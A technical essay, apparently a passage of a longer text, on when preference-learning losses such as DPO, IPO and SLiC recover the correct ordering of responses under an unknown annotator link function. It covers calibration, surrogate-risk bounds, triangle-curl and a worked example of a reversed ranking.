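# When preference losses recover the right ordering of responses under an unknown link function

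## Preference losses, link functions and what it means to recover an ordering

Preference learning is the stage of language-model training in which a model learns from comparisons instead of correct answers. A model produces two responses to a prompt, and an annotator (a person or another model) marks the better one. Developers collect thousands of these judgements and train the model to minimise a loss function, which is lower when the model agrees with the annotators. The usual loss uses a formula to convert the difference in quality between two responses into the probability that an annotator picks the better one. Nobody has established that this formula describes real annotators. If it is wrong, training may still recover some information about the quality of the responses, but not all of it.

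### Comparisons and the link function

Annotators disagree with each other, and sometimes with themselves, so it makes sense to treat each comparison as a random draw. For a prompt x and responses y1 and y2, let the preference probability η(x, y1, y2) be the chance that an annotator prefers y1 to y2. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, take η to be what comparison data fundamentally encode, whatever process produced the choices. The comparison design is the choice of which pairs annotators compare and how often. The data carry no direct information about η for pairs that no annotator saw. The prompt stays fixed in most of what follows, so the notation omits x.

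To get from η to something a model can maximise, one assumes that each response has a reward r(y), and that

η(y1, y2) = Φ(r(y1) − r(y2)),

where Φ is an increasing function called the link. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, gives the standard economic reading. The annotator perceives each response's reward plus a random shock and picks the larger total. Φ is then the cumulative distribution function of the difference between the two shocks, so choosing a link amounts to choosing a noise distribution.

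The most common choice is the logistic function, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)), which gives the Bradley–Terry model. Using the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ instead gives the probit link and Thurstone's model. Under both links, the probability that the higher-reward response wins approaches 1 as the reward difference grows, but real annotators may not be that consistent. If they pick at random on a fifth of comparisons, because they are tired or clicking through, the logistic link becomes 0.1 + 0.8σ(t). This link saturates at 0.9, so no response, however good, wins more than 90% of the time.

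| Reward difference | Logistic | Probit | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 69% | 60% |
| 1 | 73% | 84% | 68% |
| 2 | 88% | 98% | 80% |
| 4 | 98% | >99.9% | 89% |

A link can also be nearly flat around zero, so that annotators hardly notice small improvements in reward. Kallus simulates such a link by averaging two steep logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. At the largest shift, the better response wins about 51% of the time when the rewards differ by 0.5, and 94% of the time when they differ by 2.

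### How a policy becomes a score

In the older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers first fit a reward model to the comparisons. They then train the policy (the language model, seen as a probability distribution π(y | x) over responses) to earn high reward without drifting far from a reference policy π_ref, typically the same model before preference training. The objective is the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from π_ref, where β sets the strength of the restraint. This problem has an exact solution:

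π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to one.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, read this equation backwards. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x). The last term is hopeless to compute, since it sums over every possible response. But it is the same for both responses to a prompt, and the preference model only uses differences, so it cancels. What remains is the DPO score,

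s(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)),

and the score difference can stand wherever the reward difference stood. Putting it into the Bradley–Terry likelihood gives the DPO loss, −log σ(s(preferred) − s(other)), with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

The logistic link is used only in that final step, not in deriving the score, so someone who believed in a probit link could keep the score and change the likelihood. A positive score difference means that training has raised the odds of one response against the other relative to the reference policy, as Wills, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*. The policy may still give the worse response the higher probability.

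### Margin losses and the loss they replace

Let u be the score of the preferred response minus the score of the other. A margin loss is any loss of the form φ(u). Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Generalized Preference Optimization*, observed that several popular methods differ mainly in their choice of φ:

- DPO uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−u)).
- IPO (identity preference optimisation) uses the squared loss, (u − 1)².
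- SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) uses the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − u).

The logistic loss keeps falling as u grows, so a bigger gap always lowers it. The hinge loss is flat once u reaches 1, while the squared loss rises again if u goes past 1. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, designed IPO to penalise overshooting in the same way as the squared loss. If one response wins every comparison against another, the Bradley–Terry fit pushes their reward difference to infinity, and DPO drives the loser's probability to zero however large β is. With few comparisons per pair, a response can win them all by chance even when the true η is 0.8. IPO instead regresses the difference in log-ratios towards 1/(2τ), where τ is the regularisation strength. This is the squared loss above with β = 2τ.

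The SLiC entry is a modified version of the original method. In *SLiC-HF*, Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023) applied the hinge to log-probabilities rather than log-ratios to a reference policy, and added a cross-entropy term to keep the model near its starting point. A theorem about hinge losses on DPO scores therefore does not automatically cover the original method.

If the aim is to order responses correctly, the loss that matters is the 0-1 loss rather than any of these. It equals 1 for a pair in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. As a function of u, it is a step with zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent cannot minimise it. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes optimising it as intractable. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a function with a useful slope that is usually convex in u (though not in the weights of a neural network).

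A surrogate's drawback is that it responds to the size of u as well as its sign. When the scores of different pairs depend on each other, a model can lower its total loss by getting one pair wrong if that widens the gaps in other pairs. Tang and colleagues require φ to slope downwards at u = 0. For convex losses, this is the main condition for classification calibration, which guarantees that minimising the loss on a single pair gives the right sign.

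### Known, wrong and unknown links

Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the link is logistic and the model can represent the true rewards up to a constant, then in the limit of unlimited data the minimiser of the logistic loss reproduces η on essentially every pair that annotators compare.

If the link is not logistic, the logistic loss still has a sensible-looking minimiser, but it is an approximation. Pukdee and colleagues show that training finds the Bradley–Terry model closest to η in KL divergence, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often annotators compare them. The fitted model therefore depends on how often each pair is compared.

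Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards 4, 2 and 0 under the saturating link from the table. The log-odds of A beating B are then 1.42, as are the log-odds of B beating C. A logistic model that fits both pairs would put the log-odds of A beating C at 2.83, but they are 2.05, so no set of logistic scores fits all three pairs. If annotators compare only A with B and B with C, the fitted scores correctly put B halfway between the other two. If they compare only A with B and A with C, the fit puts B 1.42 below A and 0.63 above C. Both designs recover the correct order, but the fitted spacing changes with the choice of pairs even though the annotators and rewards are the same.

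Experiments suggest that a mismatched link can hurt in practice. In the reinforcement-learning tests of *Sign-SZPO* (2025), it made training slow or unstable for an online version of DPO, and a baseline that first fitted a reward model learned the wrong rewards. Another baseline also lost performance but still learned useful behaviour, which the paper attributes to that baseline's estimates keeping the correct sign even when their size was wrong. Kallus trained small policies on 1,000 simulated comparisons and found that the reward DPO achieved, at a fixed divergence from the reference policy, fell as the true link moved away from the logistic. Both experiments measured the policy's reward, so they don't show how many pairs end up in the wrong order.

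The remaining option is to treat the link as unknown and assume only that it is increasing. One can then look for a loss that works under any such link, estimate the link along with the scores, or use only ordinal information. A method can also make no claim about a link at all. Tang and colleagues assume nothing about the structure of preferences when they set up their family of losses, and the hinge loss is not the likelihood of any choice model. The question for such a loss is whether its minimiser orders responses correctly under whatever link describes the annotators.

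### What any increasing link guarantees

We can order responses by reward from pairwise majorities even when the link Φ is unknown. This requires that Φ is increasing and that Φ(0) = 1/2, so that two equally good responses each win half the time. (Annotators who favour whichever response they see first violate the second condition, but shuffling the order of presentation averages the bias away and leaves an increasing link with the right value at zero.) If A beats B more than half the time, then r(A) > r(B). If B also beats C more than half the time, then r(B) > r(C), and so r(A) > r(C). C therefore cannot beat A more than half the time, so majority preferences cannot form a cycle.

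The argument rules out cycles and also establishes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that the better of two responses does at least as well against every opponent. If r(A) > r(B), then for any third response D, r(A) − r(D) is larger than r(B) − r(D), so A beats D at least as often as B does. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons*, note that this property holds for every non-decreasing link with Φ(t) = 1 − Φ(−t), including the logistic and probit.

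The converse fails. In their counterexample, four cars run 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, and comfort falls in the same order. Buyers always take the more economical car if the gap is at least 10 kilometres per litre, and otherwise choose by comfort, with some noise. Car 1 beats car 2 with probability 6/8, car 3 beats car 4 with probability 5/8, car 1 beats car 3 with probability 7/8, and car 2 always beats car 4. These choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. But if an increasing link existed, the first two probabilities would imply r(1) − r(2) > r(3) − r(4). Rearranging gives r(1) − r(3) > r(2) − r(4), so car 1 should beat car 3 at least as often as car 2 beats car 4, but the probabilities are 7/8 and 1. No increasing link therefore fits these choices, even though the ranking of the cars is clear.

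So assuming that a link exists is stronger than assuming that an ordering exists. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which human choices were inconsistent with particular links but usually consistent with strong stochastic transitivity. That condition can fail too, and *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* (2025) develops models for data in which it does.

### Signs, rankings and scores

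The weakest goal is to recover the sign of the score difference for each compared pair, which should be positive wherever η is above one half. Wills and colleagues measure this with contextual preference accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the sign agrees with the annotator. The highest possible accuracy is the average of the larger of η and 1 − η, so if annotators split 60–40 on every pair, a perfect model scores 60%.

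Recovering a single ranking of all the responses to a prompt also requires preferences without cycles and enough comparisons to determine the order. For example, knowing that A beats both B and C doesn't tell us the order of B and C. When every response is compared with every other, however, a ranking needs neither a link function nor a surrogate loss. Under strong stochastic transitivity, a better response has at least as high an average win rate, and *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) analyses a method that counts wins. Language-model data rarely include every comparison, because the space of responses is enormous and each prompt has only a few comparisons, so the model has to generalise through its scores.

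The hardest target is to recover the scores themselves, up to two changes that don't affect the policy. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change the regularised policy, because the constant cancels in the normalisation. Kallus shows that multiplying all scores by one positive number doesn't change it either, provided the developer fixes how far the policy may diverge from the reference, because β adjusts to compensate. Any other change to the scores changes the policy. For example, suppose the reference policy gives equal probability to three responses and β = 5. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 give the middle response a probability of 13%, while rewards of 0, 9 and 10 give it 42%. The ranking is the same in both cases, but no shift or rescaling turns one set of rewards into the other.

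Many theorems that seem to contradict each other concern different targets, model classes or comparison designs. Wills and colleagues prove that the gap to the best possible accuracy is at most the square root of twice the excess logistic risk, so a model within 0.005 of the minimum loss is within 10 percentage points of the best accuracy. Mohri and Zhong prove that a model can minimize a standard surrogate loss and still have an arbitrarily high ranking error. Both results are correct because they make different assumptions about the model. Wills and colleagues measure excess risk against the best unrestricted predictor, which can give each pair its own value without keeping scores consistent across pairs. Mohri and Zhong restrict the model to a class whose score differences are all tiny on some pairs, and put all of the data on one such pair. The word "ranking" can also mislead, because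 Kallus uses it for an objective that compares one pair's score difference with another's, rather than for ordering the two responses within a pair.

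## The case that a calibrated loss needs no link function

To tell which of two responses is better, we only need to know whether η is above or below one half. An unknown link changes how far η is from one half, but every increasing link with Φ(0) = 1/2 puts it on the correct side. This suggests that a loss that finds the correct side for every possible η will order each pair correctly whatever link produced the choices, so nobody has to know or estimate the link. Since an increasing link also rules out cycles, the correctly ordered pairs form a correct ranking. In the early 2000s, statisticians studying classification worked out which losses find the correct side for every η.

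### Comparisons as a classification problem

In binary classification, a model predicts one of two labels for an input, such as whether an email is spam or not. Preference data have the same form. The input is a prompt x with two responses, y1 and y2, and the label is +1 if the annotator prefers y1 and −1 if the annotator prefers y2. Tang and colleagues derive their family of losses from this correspondence, and *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) uses it to replace the logistic loss in reward modelling with other losses. The model outputs a number u = f(x, y1, y2), and the sign of u is its prediction. For now, f can be any function of the prompt and the two responses, not only a difference between two scores.

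Suppose that many annotators compare the same pair. A fraction η of them prefer y1, and each of their judgements adds a loss of φ(u). The rest prefer y2, and each of theirs adds φ(−u). The expected loss on the pair, known as the conditional risk, is

C(u) = ηφ(u) + (1 − η)φ(−u).

The annotators' link affects C only through η. A 60–40 split could come from a reward difference of 0.41 under the logistic link, 0.25 under the probit link or 0.51 under the saturating link described earlier. In all three cases η is 0.6, so C is the same function with the same minimum.

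Because f is unrestricted, changing its output on one pair does not affect any other pair, so minimising the average loss splits into a separate problem for each pair. Classification calibration means that each of these problems has a solution with the correct sign. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) defines it by comparing the lowest conditional risk that any u can reach with the lowest that a u with the wrong sign can reach, counting zero as wrong. A loss is calibrated if the wrong-sign value is strictly higher for every η other than 1/2.

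The definition requires a gap between the two numbers because training only approaches the minimum. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and Waggoner (2022), in *An Embedding Framework for the Design and Analysis of Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates*, give an example of what goes wrong without one. At η = 0.6 the hinge loss has its minimum at u = 1. If we declared y1 the better response only when u is at least 1, the minimiser would get the correct label, but outputs of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 would all get the wrong one, even as their expected loss approached the minimum. With the cut-off at zero, any output whose expected loss is close enough to the minimum gets the correct label.

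Checking one pair at a time is enough, because Bartlett and colleagues prove that a loss is calibrated if and only if it is consistent. A loss is consistent if, for any distribution of data, driving the excess surrogate risk to zero also drives the excess 0-1 risk to zero.

### The slope at zero

Bartlett and colleagues prove that a convex loss φ is calibrated exactly when it is differentiable at zero and its slope there is negative. The proof below assumes η > 1/2, so the correct sign is positive. The case η < 1/2 follows by symmetry.

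Suppose first that φ has a negative slope φ′(0). The slope of C at zero is

ηφ′(0) − (1 − η)φ′(0) = (2η − 1)φ′(0),

which is also negative, so a small positive u has a lower risk than u = 0. Since C is convex, it never drops below its tangent at zero, and to the left of zero that tangent is above C(0). So every negative u has a risk of at least C(0), and some positive u does strictly better. The loss is calibrated.

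If φ is differentiable and its slope at zero is positive or zero, then the slope of C at zero is also positive or zero. Since C is convex, no positive u has a lower risk than u = 0, so the loss isn't calibrated.

The remaining possibility is that φ has a corner at zero, with slope a on the left and a larger slope b on the right. Just to the right of zero, C has slope ηb − (1 − η)a. At η = 1/2 this equals (b − a)/2, which is positive, and it stays positive for η slightly above 1/2. For those values of η, the correct sign is positive, but C is lower at u = 0 than at any positive u. The loss therefore isn't calibrated, which completes the proof.

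A convex, decreasing loss can still fail if it has a corner at zero. Bartlett and colleagues consider a loss that equals e^(−u) for positive u and e^(−2u) for negative u, so its slope jumps from −2 to −1 at zero. Just to the right of zero, C has slope 2 − 3η, which is positive until η reaches 2/3. If annotators split 60–40, the best output is therefore exactly zero, and the model doesn't learn which response they prefer.

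The hinge loss max(0, 1 − u) also has a corner, but it is harmless because it is at u = 1. With the corner at zero, the loss becomes max(0, −u), which a model can reduce to zero by treating all responses as equal. The logistic, exponential, squared and hinge losses have slopes of −1/2, −1, −2 and −1 at zero. These are all negative, so all four losses pass the test. As Tang and colleagues formulate them, DPO, IPO and SLiC all use calibrated losses.

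### One pair under four losses

For a pair with η = 0.6, the conditional risk under the squared loss is 0.6(u − 1)² + 0.4(u + 1)², which simplifies to u² − 0.4u + 1 and has its minimum at u = 0.2. Under the hinge loss, the risk is 1 − 0.2u between −1 and 1. It falls until u = 1 and rises afterwards, so the minimum is at u = 1. *Statistical Behavior and Consistency of Classification Methods Based on Convex Risk Minimization* (Zhang, 2004) lists the general formulas.

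| Loss | Minimising u | At η = 0.6 | At η = 0.9 | η recovered from u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.405 | 2.197 | σ(u) |
| Exponential | ½ log(η/(1 − η)) | 0.203 | 1.099 | σ(2u) |
| Squared | 2η − 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | (1 + u)/2 |
| Hinge | +1 or −1 | 1 | 1 | only whether η > 1/2 |

All four losses give u the correct sign, but its size differs by up to a factor of five at η = 0.6. When u is a difference in DPO scores, its size determines how far the policy moves. With β = 0.1, the squared loss multiplies the reference policy's odds of the better response against the other by about 7, the logistic loss by about 58, and the hinge loss by about 22,000.

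That comparison exaggerates the practical difference, because developers tune β separately for each loss. Tang and colleagues did this for a summarisation task. They relabelled a dataset of human comparisons with an 11-billion-parameter preference model, then trained policies on it with several losses and several values of β. Each loss produced its best policy at about the same KL divergence from the reference, but at a different β. In a separate test, a language model judged 2,000 summaries from each policy. The losses performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

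These results fit the view that calibrated losses are largely interchangeable, but the evidence is indirect because both tests measured the quality of generated summaries rather than the share of pairs in the correct order. Changing β does not make the losses equivalent either, because only the logistic and exponential minimisers are rescalings of each other. Raising η from 0.6 to 0.9 multiplies both of these by 5.4, but it multiplies the squared-loss minimiser by 4 and leaves the hinge minimiser unchanged.

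### What a score reveals about η

An unrestricted model trained with the logistic loss learns both which response is preferred and the preference probability η, even if the annotators' link isn't logistic. Applying σ to the model's output gives η, so the output is the log-odds of the choice, which may not be the difference in reward. For annotators with a probit link, an output of 0.405 correctly encodes a 60% preference, although the reward difference is 0.253.

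The argument uses proper losses. If a model forecasts that y1 will win with probability q, a loss on q is proper when forecasting the true probability, q = η, minimises its expected value, and strictly proper when no other forecast does as well. The log loss, which is the negative log of the probability forecast for the outcome that occurs, is strictly proper. A proper composite loss converts a score into a forecast and applies a proper loss to that forecast. For example, the logistic loss converts a score u into the forecast σ(u) and applies the log loss. Researchers in this area also call the conversion between scores and forecasts a link, but it is part of the loss and known to the developer, whereas the annotators' link is a property of the annotators. To distinguish the two, we can call the loss's conversion its readout.

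For a differentiable margin loss, we can find the readout by setting the slope of C to zero and solving for η:

η = φ′(−u) / (φ′(u) + φ′(−u)).

This produces the last column of the table for the logistic, exponential and squared losses. For the hinge loss, both slopes equal −1 whenever u is between −1 and 1, so the formula gives 1/2 throughout that range and there is no readout. Finocchiaro and colleagues explain that the hinge loss is exactly twice the 0-1 loss at u = 1 and u = −1, and that the expected loss is minimised at one of those two points unless η is 0, 1/2 or 1. Minimising the hinge loss therefore shows only which response annotators prefer, so a 51–49 split gives the same output as a 99–1 split.

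Zhang explained why convex losses work by showing that minimising one can be a way of estimating the probability η. Researchers had mostly regarded these losses as just a tractable substitute for the 0-1 loss. Zhang also showed that each loss has its own measure of the distance between the estimate and the true η, which for the logistic loss is KL divergence.

### Losses that are not convex

Calibration doesn't require convexity. Suppose φ is strictly decreasing and η > 1/2. Changing an output from −t to t, with t > 0, changes the conditional risk by (2η − 1)(φ(t) − φ(−t)), which is negative. So for outputs of the same size, the correct sign always gives lower risk. If φ is also continuous and has a negative slope at zero, then u = 0 isn't optimal either, and the loss is calibrated. Tang and colleagues' list includes one such loss, the Savage loss 1/(1 + e^u)². It is the squared error of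 the forecast σ(u), and it has the same minimiser as the logistic loss even though it isn't convex.

*DPO Unchained* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) goes further in separating the loss from the choice model. Many successors to DPO still justify their losses with the Bradley–Terry model. Zhou and colleagues prove that for any strictly decreasing training loss and any strictly increasing function from scores to choice probabilities, there is a strictly proper loss that connects them. A developer can therefore choose a training loss, even a non-convex one, without matching it to the annotators' link. The framework also lets annotators decline to choose, in which case the probabilities of preferring y1 and preferring y2 add up to less than one.

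However, this theorem doesn't guarantee that training recovers η. A proper loss has one formula when y1 wins and another when y2 wins. The theorem sets one formula equal to the developer's loss and constructs the other to make the pair proper. But training on comparisons applies the developer's loss to whichever response wins, so the constructed formula may not be the one used. If a developer combines the logistic loss with a probit choice model, a 60–40 pair still gets an output of 0.405, which the probit model converts to 66% rather than 60%.

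The theorem doesn't guarantee the correct sign either. Bartlett and colleagues' example loss with a corner at zero is strictly decreasing, so it satisfies the theorem's conditions, yet it scores a 60–40 pair as a tie. IPO's squared loss is calibrated but falls outside the theorem because it rises again after u = 1. Zhou and colleagues' choice model also assigns one utility to each response and makes choices depend on utility differences. It leaves the link's shape open but still assumes that a link exists.

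There is little evidence so far that the extra freedom improves training. Zhou and colleagues compared a new loss with the exponential loss at three parameter settings, in what they describe as a toy experiment. The new loss won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of the comparisons.

### How surrogate risk limits the number of errors

Calibration describes what happens at the minimum of the surrogate risk, but in practice training stops before reaching it. So we also want to know how many pairs can be in the wrong order when the risk is close to its minimum.

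Ordering a pair wrongly costs |2η − 1| in accuracy. On a 60–40 pair, for instance, the model agrees with 40% of annotators instead of 60%, which is a loss of 20 percentage points. The same mistake also raises the surrogate risk. Let H(η) be the minimum of C. For a convex calibrated loss, the least costly output without the correct sign is u = 0, where the risk is φ(0). The mistake therefore adds at least φ(0) − H(η). Writing θ for the accuracy lost, so that η = (1 + θ)/2 when y1 is better, gives the function that Bartlett and colleagues call the ψ-transform:

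ψ(θ) = φ(0) − H((1 + θ)/2).

So ψ(θ) is the smallest increase in surrogate risk that can accompany a mistake costing θ in accuracy. Since ψ is convex, Jensen's inequality extends the bound from one pair to the average over all pairs:

ψ(excess 0-1 risk) ≤ excess surrogate risk.

Zhang had proved bounds of this kind for losses where the excess risk of a tie grows at least as fast as some power of the distance between η and 1/2. Bartlett and colleagues simplified the argument and extended it to every calibrated loss. They also proved that ψ is the largest function for which the inequality holds for all distributions.

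For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so an excess risk of 0.01 allows at most 1 percentage point of lost accuracy. The limit is 10 points for the squared loss, where ψ(θ) = θ², and 14 points for the exponential loss, where ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²). The logistic loss has nearly the same limit as the exponential, since its ψ is close to θ²/2 when θ is small. These limits alone don't show which loss is better, because an excess of 0.01 may be much harder to reach with one loss than with another. Finocchiaro and colleagues show that every consistent convex loss made of straight segments has a linear bound, as the hinge loss does. In exchange, the hinge loss produces scores that don't show how strongly annotators agree. The guarantee can also weaken if we need something beyond pairwise accuracy, as when Kallus uses a surrogate to bound AUC and then policy error.

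These limits are worst cases, and they improve when annotators mostly agree. If every pair splits at least 80–20, ordering a pair wrongly lowers expected accuracy on that pair by at least 0.6 and adds at least 0.193 to its logistic risk. An excess logistic risk of 0.01 then lowers accuracy by at most about 3 percentage points, instead of 14. Zhang proves a general version of this improvement for data in which η is rarely near one half, as do Bartlett and colleagues.

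### The bound for DPO

Wills and colleagues apply this theory to DPO. Their target is contextual preference accuracy, which gives half credit for a pair when u = 0. They first prove Fisher consistency, which here means that any unrestricted predictor that minimises the logistic risk also maximises this accuracy. This holds because the minimiser is log(η/(1 − η)), which is positive exactly when η > 1/2.

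The proof of their accuracy bound, √2 times the square root of the excess logistic risk, starts with a single pair. Let q = σ(u) be the model's forecast that y1 wins. The excess logistic risk on the pair is the KL divergence between the true and forecast probabilities,

K = η log(η/q) + (1 − η) log((1 − η)/(1 − q)).

Pinsker's inequality bounds the difference between two probabilities in terms of their KL divergence. Here it gives |η − q| ≤ √(K/2).

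If the model orders the pair wrongly, η and q are on opposite sides of one half, so η is closer to one half than to q. The lost accuracy, 2|η − 1/2|, is therefore less than 2|η − q|. A tie loses |η − 1/2|, and a correct ordering loses nothing. In every case, the lost accuracy is at most 2√(K/2) = √(2K). Averaging over pairs completes the proof, because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

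A model with an excess risk of 0.01 therefore loses at most √0.02, or about 14 percentage points, of accuracy. This bound is nearly exact. Suppose annotators split 57–43 on every pair and the model's outputs are all just on the wrong side of zero. The model's accuracy is then 43% instead of 57%, a loss of 14 points, but its excess logistic risk is 0.0098.

The result isn't new mathematics, as Wills and colleagues acknowledge, since substituting the logistic loss into Zhang's theorem gives the same factor of √2. Their contribution is to connect the result to what DPO does to a policy. The bound is hard to use as a diagnostic because a developer sees the total loss, not the excess. On pairs that all split 60–40, a perfect predictor has a logistic risk of 0.673 and a predictor that always outputs zero has a risk of 0.693. If a model's loss is 0.683, the developer can't tell whether the model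 has an excess of 0.01 or the annotators are closer to an even split than expected. To distinguish the two, the developer would need to estimate η, for example by having several annotators judge the same pairs.

### The condition on the predictor

These guarantees assume that the predictor can be any function of the prompt and the pair of responses. Errors can come from having too little data, using too limited a model, or replacing the 0-1 loss with a surrogate. To isolate the effect of the surrogate, Bartlett and colleagues assumed unlimited data and allowed every possible function.

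Reward models and DPO instead compute u as s(y1) − s(y2), with one score for each response. Tang and colleagues note that a general preference model could depend on the two responses in any way, and they attribute the use of score differences to the goal of maximising a reward. A developer could train a general model to judge pairs, but it wouldn't give the single score per response that the DPO policy formula needs.

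When each response has one score, the difference between A and C must equal the difference between A and B plus the difference between B and C. In the earlier example, three responses have rewards 4, 2 and 0 and the link saturates. The hinge loss has its minimum at u = 1 on all three pairs, but if A is 1 above B and B is 1 above C, then A is 2 above C. The squared loss has its minimum at 0.61 for A against B and for B against C, and at 0.77 for A against C, but scores that match the first two minima put A 1.22 above C. The logistic loss has the same problem with this link, and Wills and colleagues measure the mismatch in the log-odds with a quantity called triangle-curl.

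Their accuracy bound still holds for score differences because it applies to every function, but the excess risk in the bound may no longer be able to reach zero, however large the network is. Mohri and Zhong similarly note that consistency over all functions guarantees nothing for a limited model class, and they use H-consistency instead. We can no longer tell from the slope of the loss at zero whether training finds the correct order, because lowering the loss on one pair may require changing the model's output on others.

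## How fitting one score per response can reverse an ordering

With only one score per response, training has to trade off how well it fits different pairs. That trade-off can put two responses in the wrong order, even with unlimited data and a calibrated loss.

### The closest set of scores

For the logistic loss, the projection result of Pukdee and colleagues shows exactly what this trade-off minimises. Let w_ij be the share of comparisons between responses i and j, η_ij the probability that annotators prefer i, and q_ij = σ(s_i − s_j) the model's forecast. The expected loss on the pair is its lowest possible value plus the KL divergence between η_ij and q_ij. Training can't change the lowest value, which depends only on the annotators, so it minimises

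Σ w_ij KL(η_ij ‖ q_ij),

where the sum runs over pairs. The result is a projection of the true preference probabilities onto those that logistic scores can produce. If no scores match every η exactly, the weights decide which pairs absorb the error.

Pukdee and colleagues checked this on synthetic data with 16 responses. They built one set of preference probabilities that follows the Bradley–Terry model and another that doesn't but has the same projection. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the error in the learned scores fell from about 0.25 to below 0.1 in both cases. The average error in the predicted preference probabilities fell to 2.8 percentage points in the first case, but was still 6.6 points in the second. More data brought the model closer to the projection, which differs from η in the second case.

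We can see what the projection preserves by setting the derivative of the loss with respect to one score, s_i, to zero:

Σ_j w_ij σ(s_i − s_j) = Σ_j w_ij η_ij.

The right-hand side measures how often response i wins across all its comparisons, and the left-hand side how often the model predicts it will win. The fit therefore reproduces each response's overall win rate against the opponents it faced, but not necessarily its record against any particular opponent. Two responses with different opponents can have the same win rate and different scores, because the model adjusts for the strength of the opponents. It makes this adjustment with the logistic link, so the adjustment is wrong if the annotators have a different link.

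### Triangle-curl

Score differences cancel around any triangle of responses, but the log-odds of real preferences may not. Writing f(y1, y2) for the log-odds that annotators prefer y1 to y2, Wills and colleagues define the curl of three responses as

f(y1, y2) + f(y2, y3) + f(y3, y1).

Triangle-curl, which they write as I, is the average squared curl over three responses drawn independently from the same distribution. They prove that I is zero exactly when the Bradley–Terry model fits the preferences. If the model fits, the score differences cancel around every triangle, so the curl is zero. For the converse, we can pick any reference response and score every response by its log-odds of beating the reference. If the curl is zero on every triangle that includes the reference, the difference between any two scores equals the log-odds for that pair.

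Cyclic preferences have curl, but as Wills and colleagues point out, so can preferences with a perfectly consistent order. In fact almost any link other than the logistic produces it. Let g(t) be the log-odds of a win at reward difference t. If A is a above B and B is b above C, then A is a + b above C, and the curl is

g(a) + g(b) − g(a + b).

This is zero for every a and b only if g is additive, and the only increasing additive functions are straight lines through zero. Then g(t) = kt, which gives Φ(t) = σ(kt), the logistic link up to a change of scale. Under any other link, the curl is non-zero for some spacing of rewards, though it can happen to be zero for a particular small set of responses.

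The sign of the curl shows which way the link departs from the logistic. In the earlier example with rewards 4, 2 and 0 and a saturating link, the log-odds were 1.42 for each neighbouring pair but only 2.05 for the outer pair, so the curl is 0.78. Under the probit link, three responses with rewards spaced 1 apart have log-odds of 1.67 for each neighbouring pair and 3.76 for the outer pair, so the curl is −0.42.

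Triangle-curl limits how low the logistic risk can go. Wills and colleagues prove that with unrestricted scores, the lowest attainable excess risk is at most I/24, and at least δ²I/6 if all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. Both bounds come from the curvature of the loss. The second derivative of the logistic risk on a pair is σ(u)(1 − σ(u)), which never exceeds 1/4, so an error of e in the log-odds adds at most e²/8 to the risk. The best least-squares scores give each response its average log-odds against a random opponent, and their mean squared error is I/3. Multiplying this by 1/8 gives I/24. The lower bound follows in the same way, using a curvature of at least δ².

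For a limited class of scores, the upper bound has a second term, the class's error in approximating those least-squares scores. A bigger neural network can reduce this term but not the curl.

For the three responses above, drawn with equal probability, I is 0.137. With δ = 0.08, the lowest excess risk is between 0.00015 and 0.0057 by the bounds, and 0.0030 by direct calculation. The best logistic scores are still in the correct order, at 1.21, 0 and −1.21. So curl guarantees some error in the forecasts but doesn't necessarily put any pair in the wrong order.

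### Four responses, three kinds of comparison

The fitted order can be wrong after adding a fourth response if some pairs are compared more often than others. Suppose the true rewards are A = 3, B = 2, Y = 1 and X = 0, and the link has Φ(1) = 0.8 and Φ(3) = 0.9. These values are realistic for annotators who are sometimes careless. If they choose at random on a fifth of comparisons and otherwise follow a logistic link twice as steep as the usual one, the two probabilities are 0.805 and 0.898.

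Annotators compare only three pairs, all equally often:

| Pair | Reward difference | η | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A against X | 3 | 0.9 | 2.197 |
| Y against X | 1 | 0.8 | 1.386 |
| B against Y | 1 | 0.8 | 1.386 |

These pairs form a chain, A–X–Y–B, with no loop, so the logistic model can fit all three exactly. With X's score set to zero, A scores 2.197, Y scores 1.386 and B scores 2.773. The model therefore ranks B above A and predicts that B will beat A 64% of the time, when in fact A beats B 80% of the time.

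The error arises because the logistic model multiplies odds along a chain of comparisons. B's odds against Y are 4 to 1, and Y's odds against X are 4 to 1, so the model assigns B odds of 16 to 1 against X. A's odds against X are 9 to 1, so the model ranks A below B. But the link in this example levels off near 90%, like the saturating link described earlier. If annotators compared B with X directly, B would win about 89% of the time, not the 94% the model predicts.

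Other losses also reverse the order of A and B. On a chain, each pair gets the score difference that is optimal for that pair alone. The squared loss puts A 0.8 above X, but it puts Y 0.6 above X and B 0.6 above Y, so B is 1.2 above X. The hinge loss gives every pair a difference of 1, so A is 1 above X and B is 2 above X. All of these losses are calibrated and give the correct sign for every pair that annotators compared.

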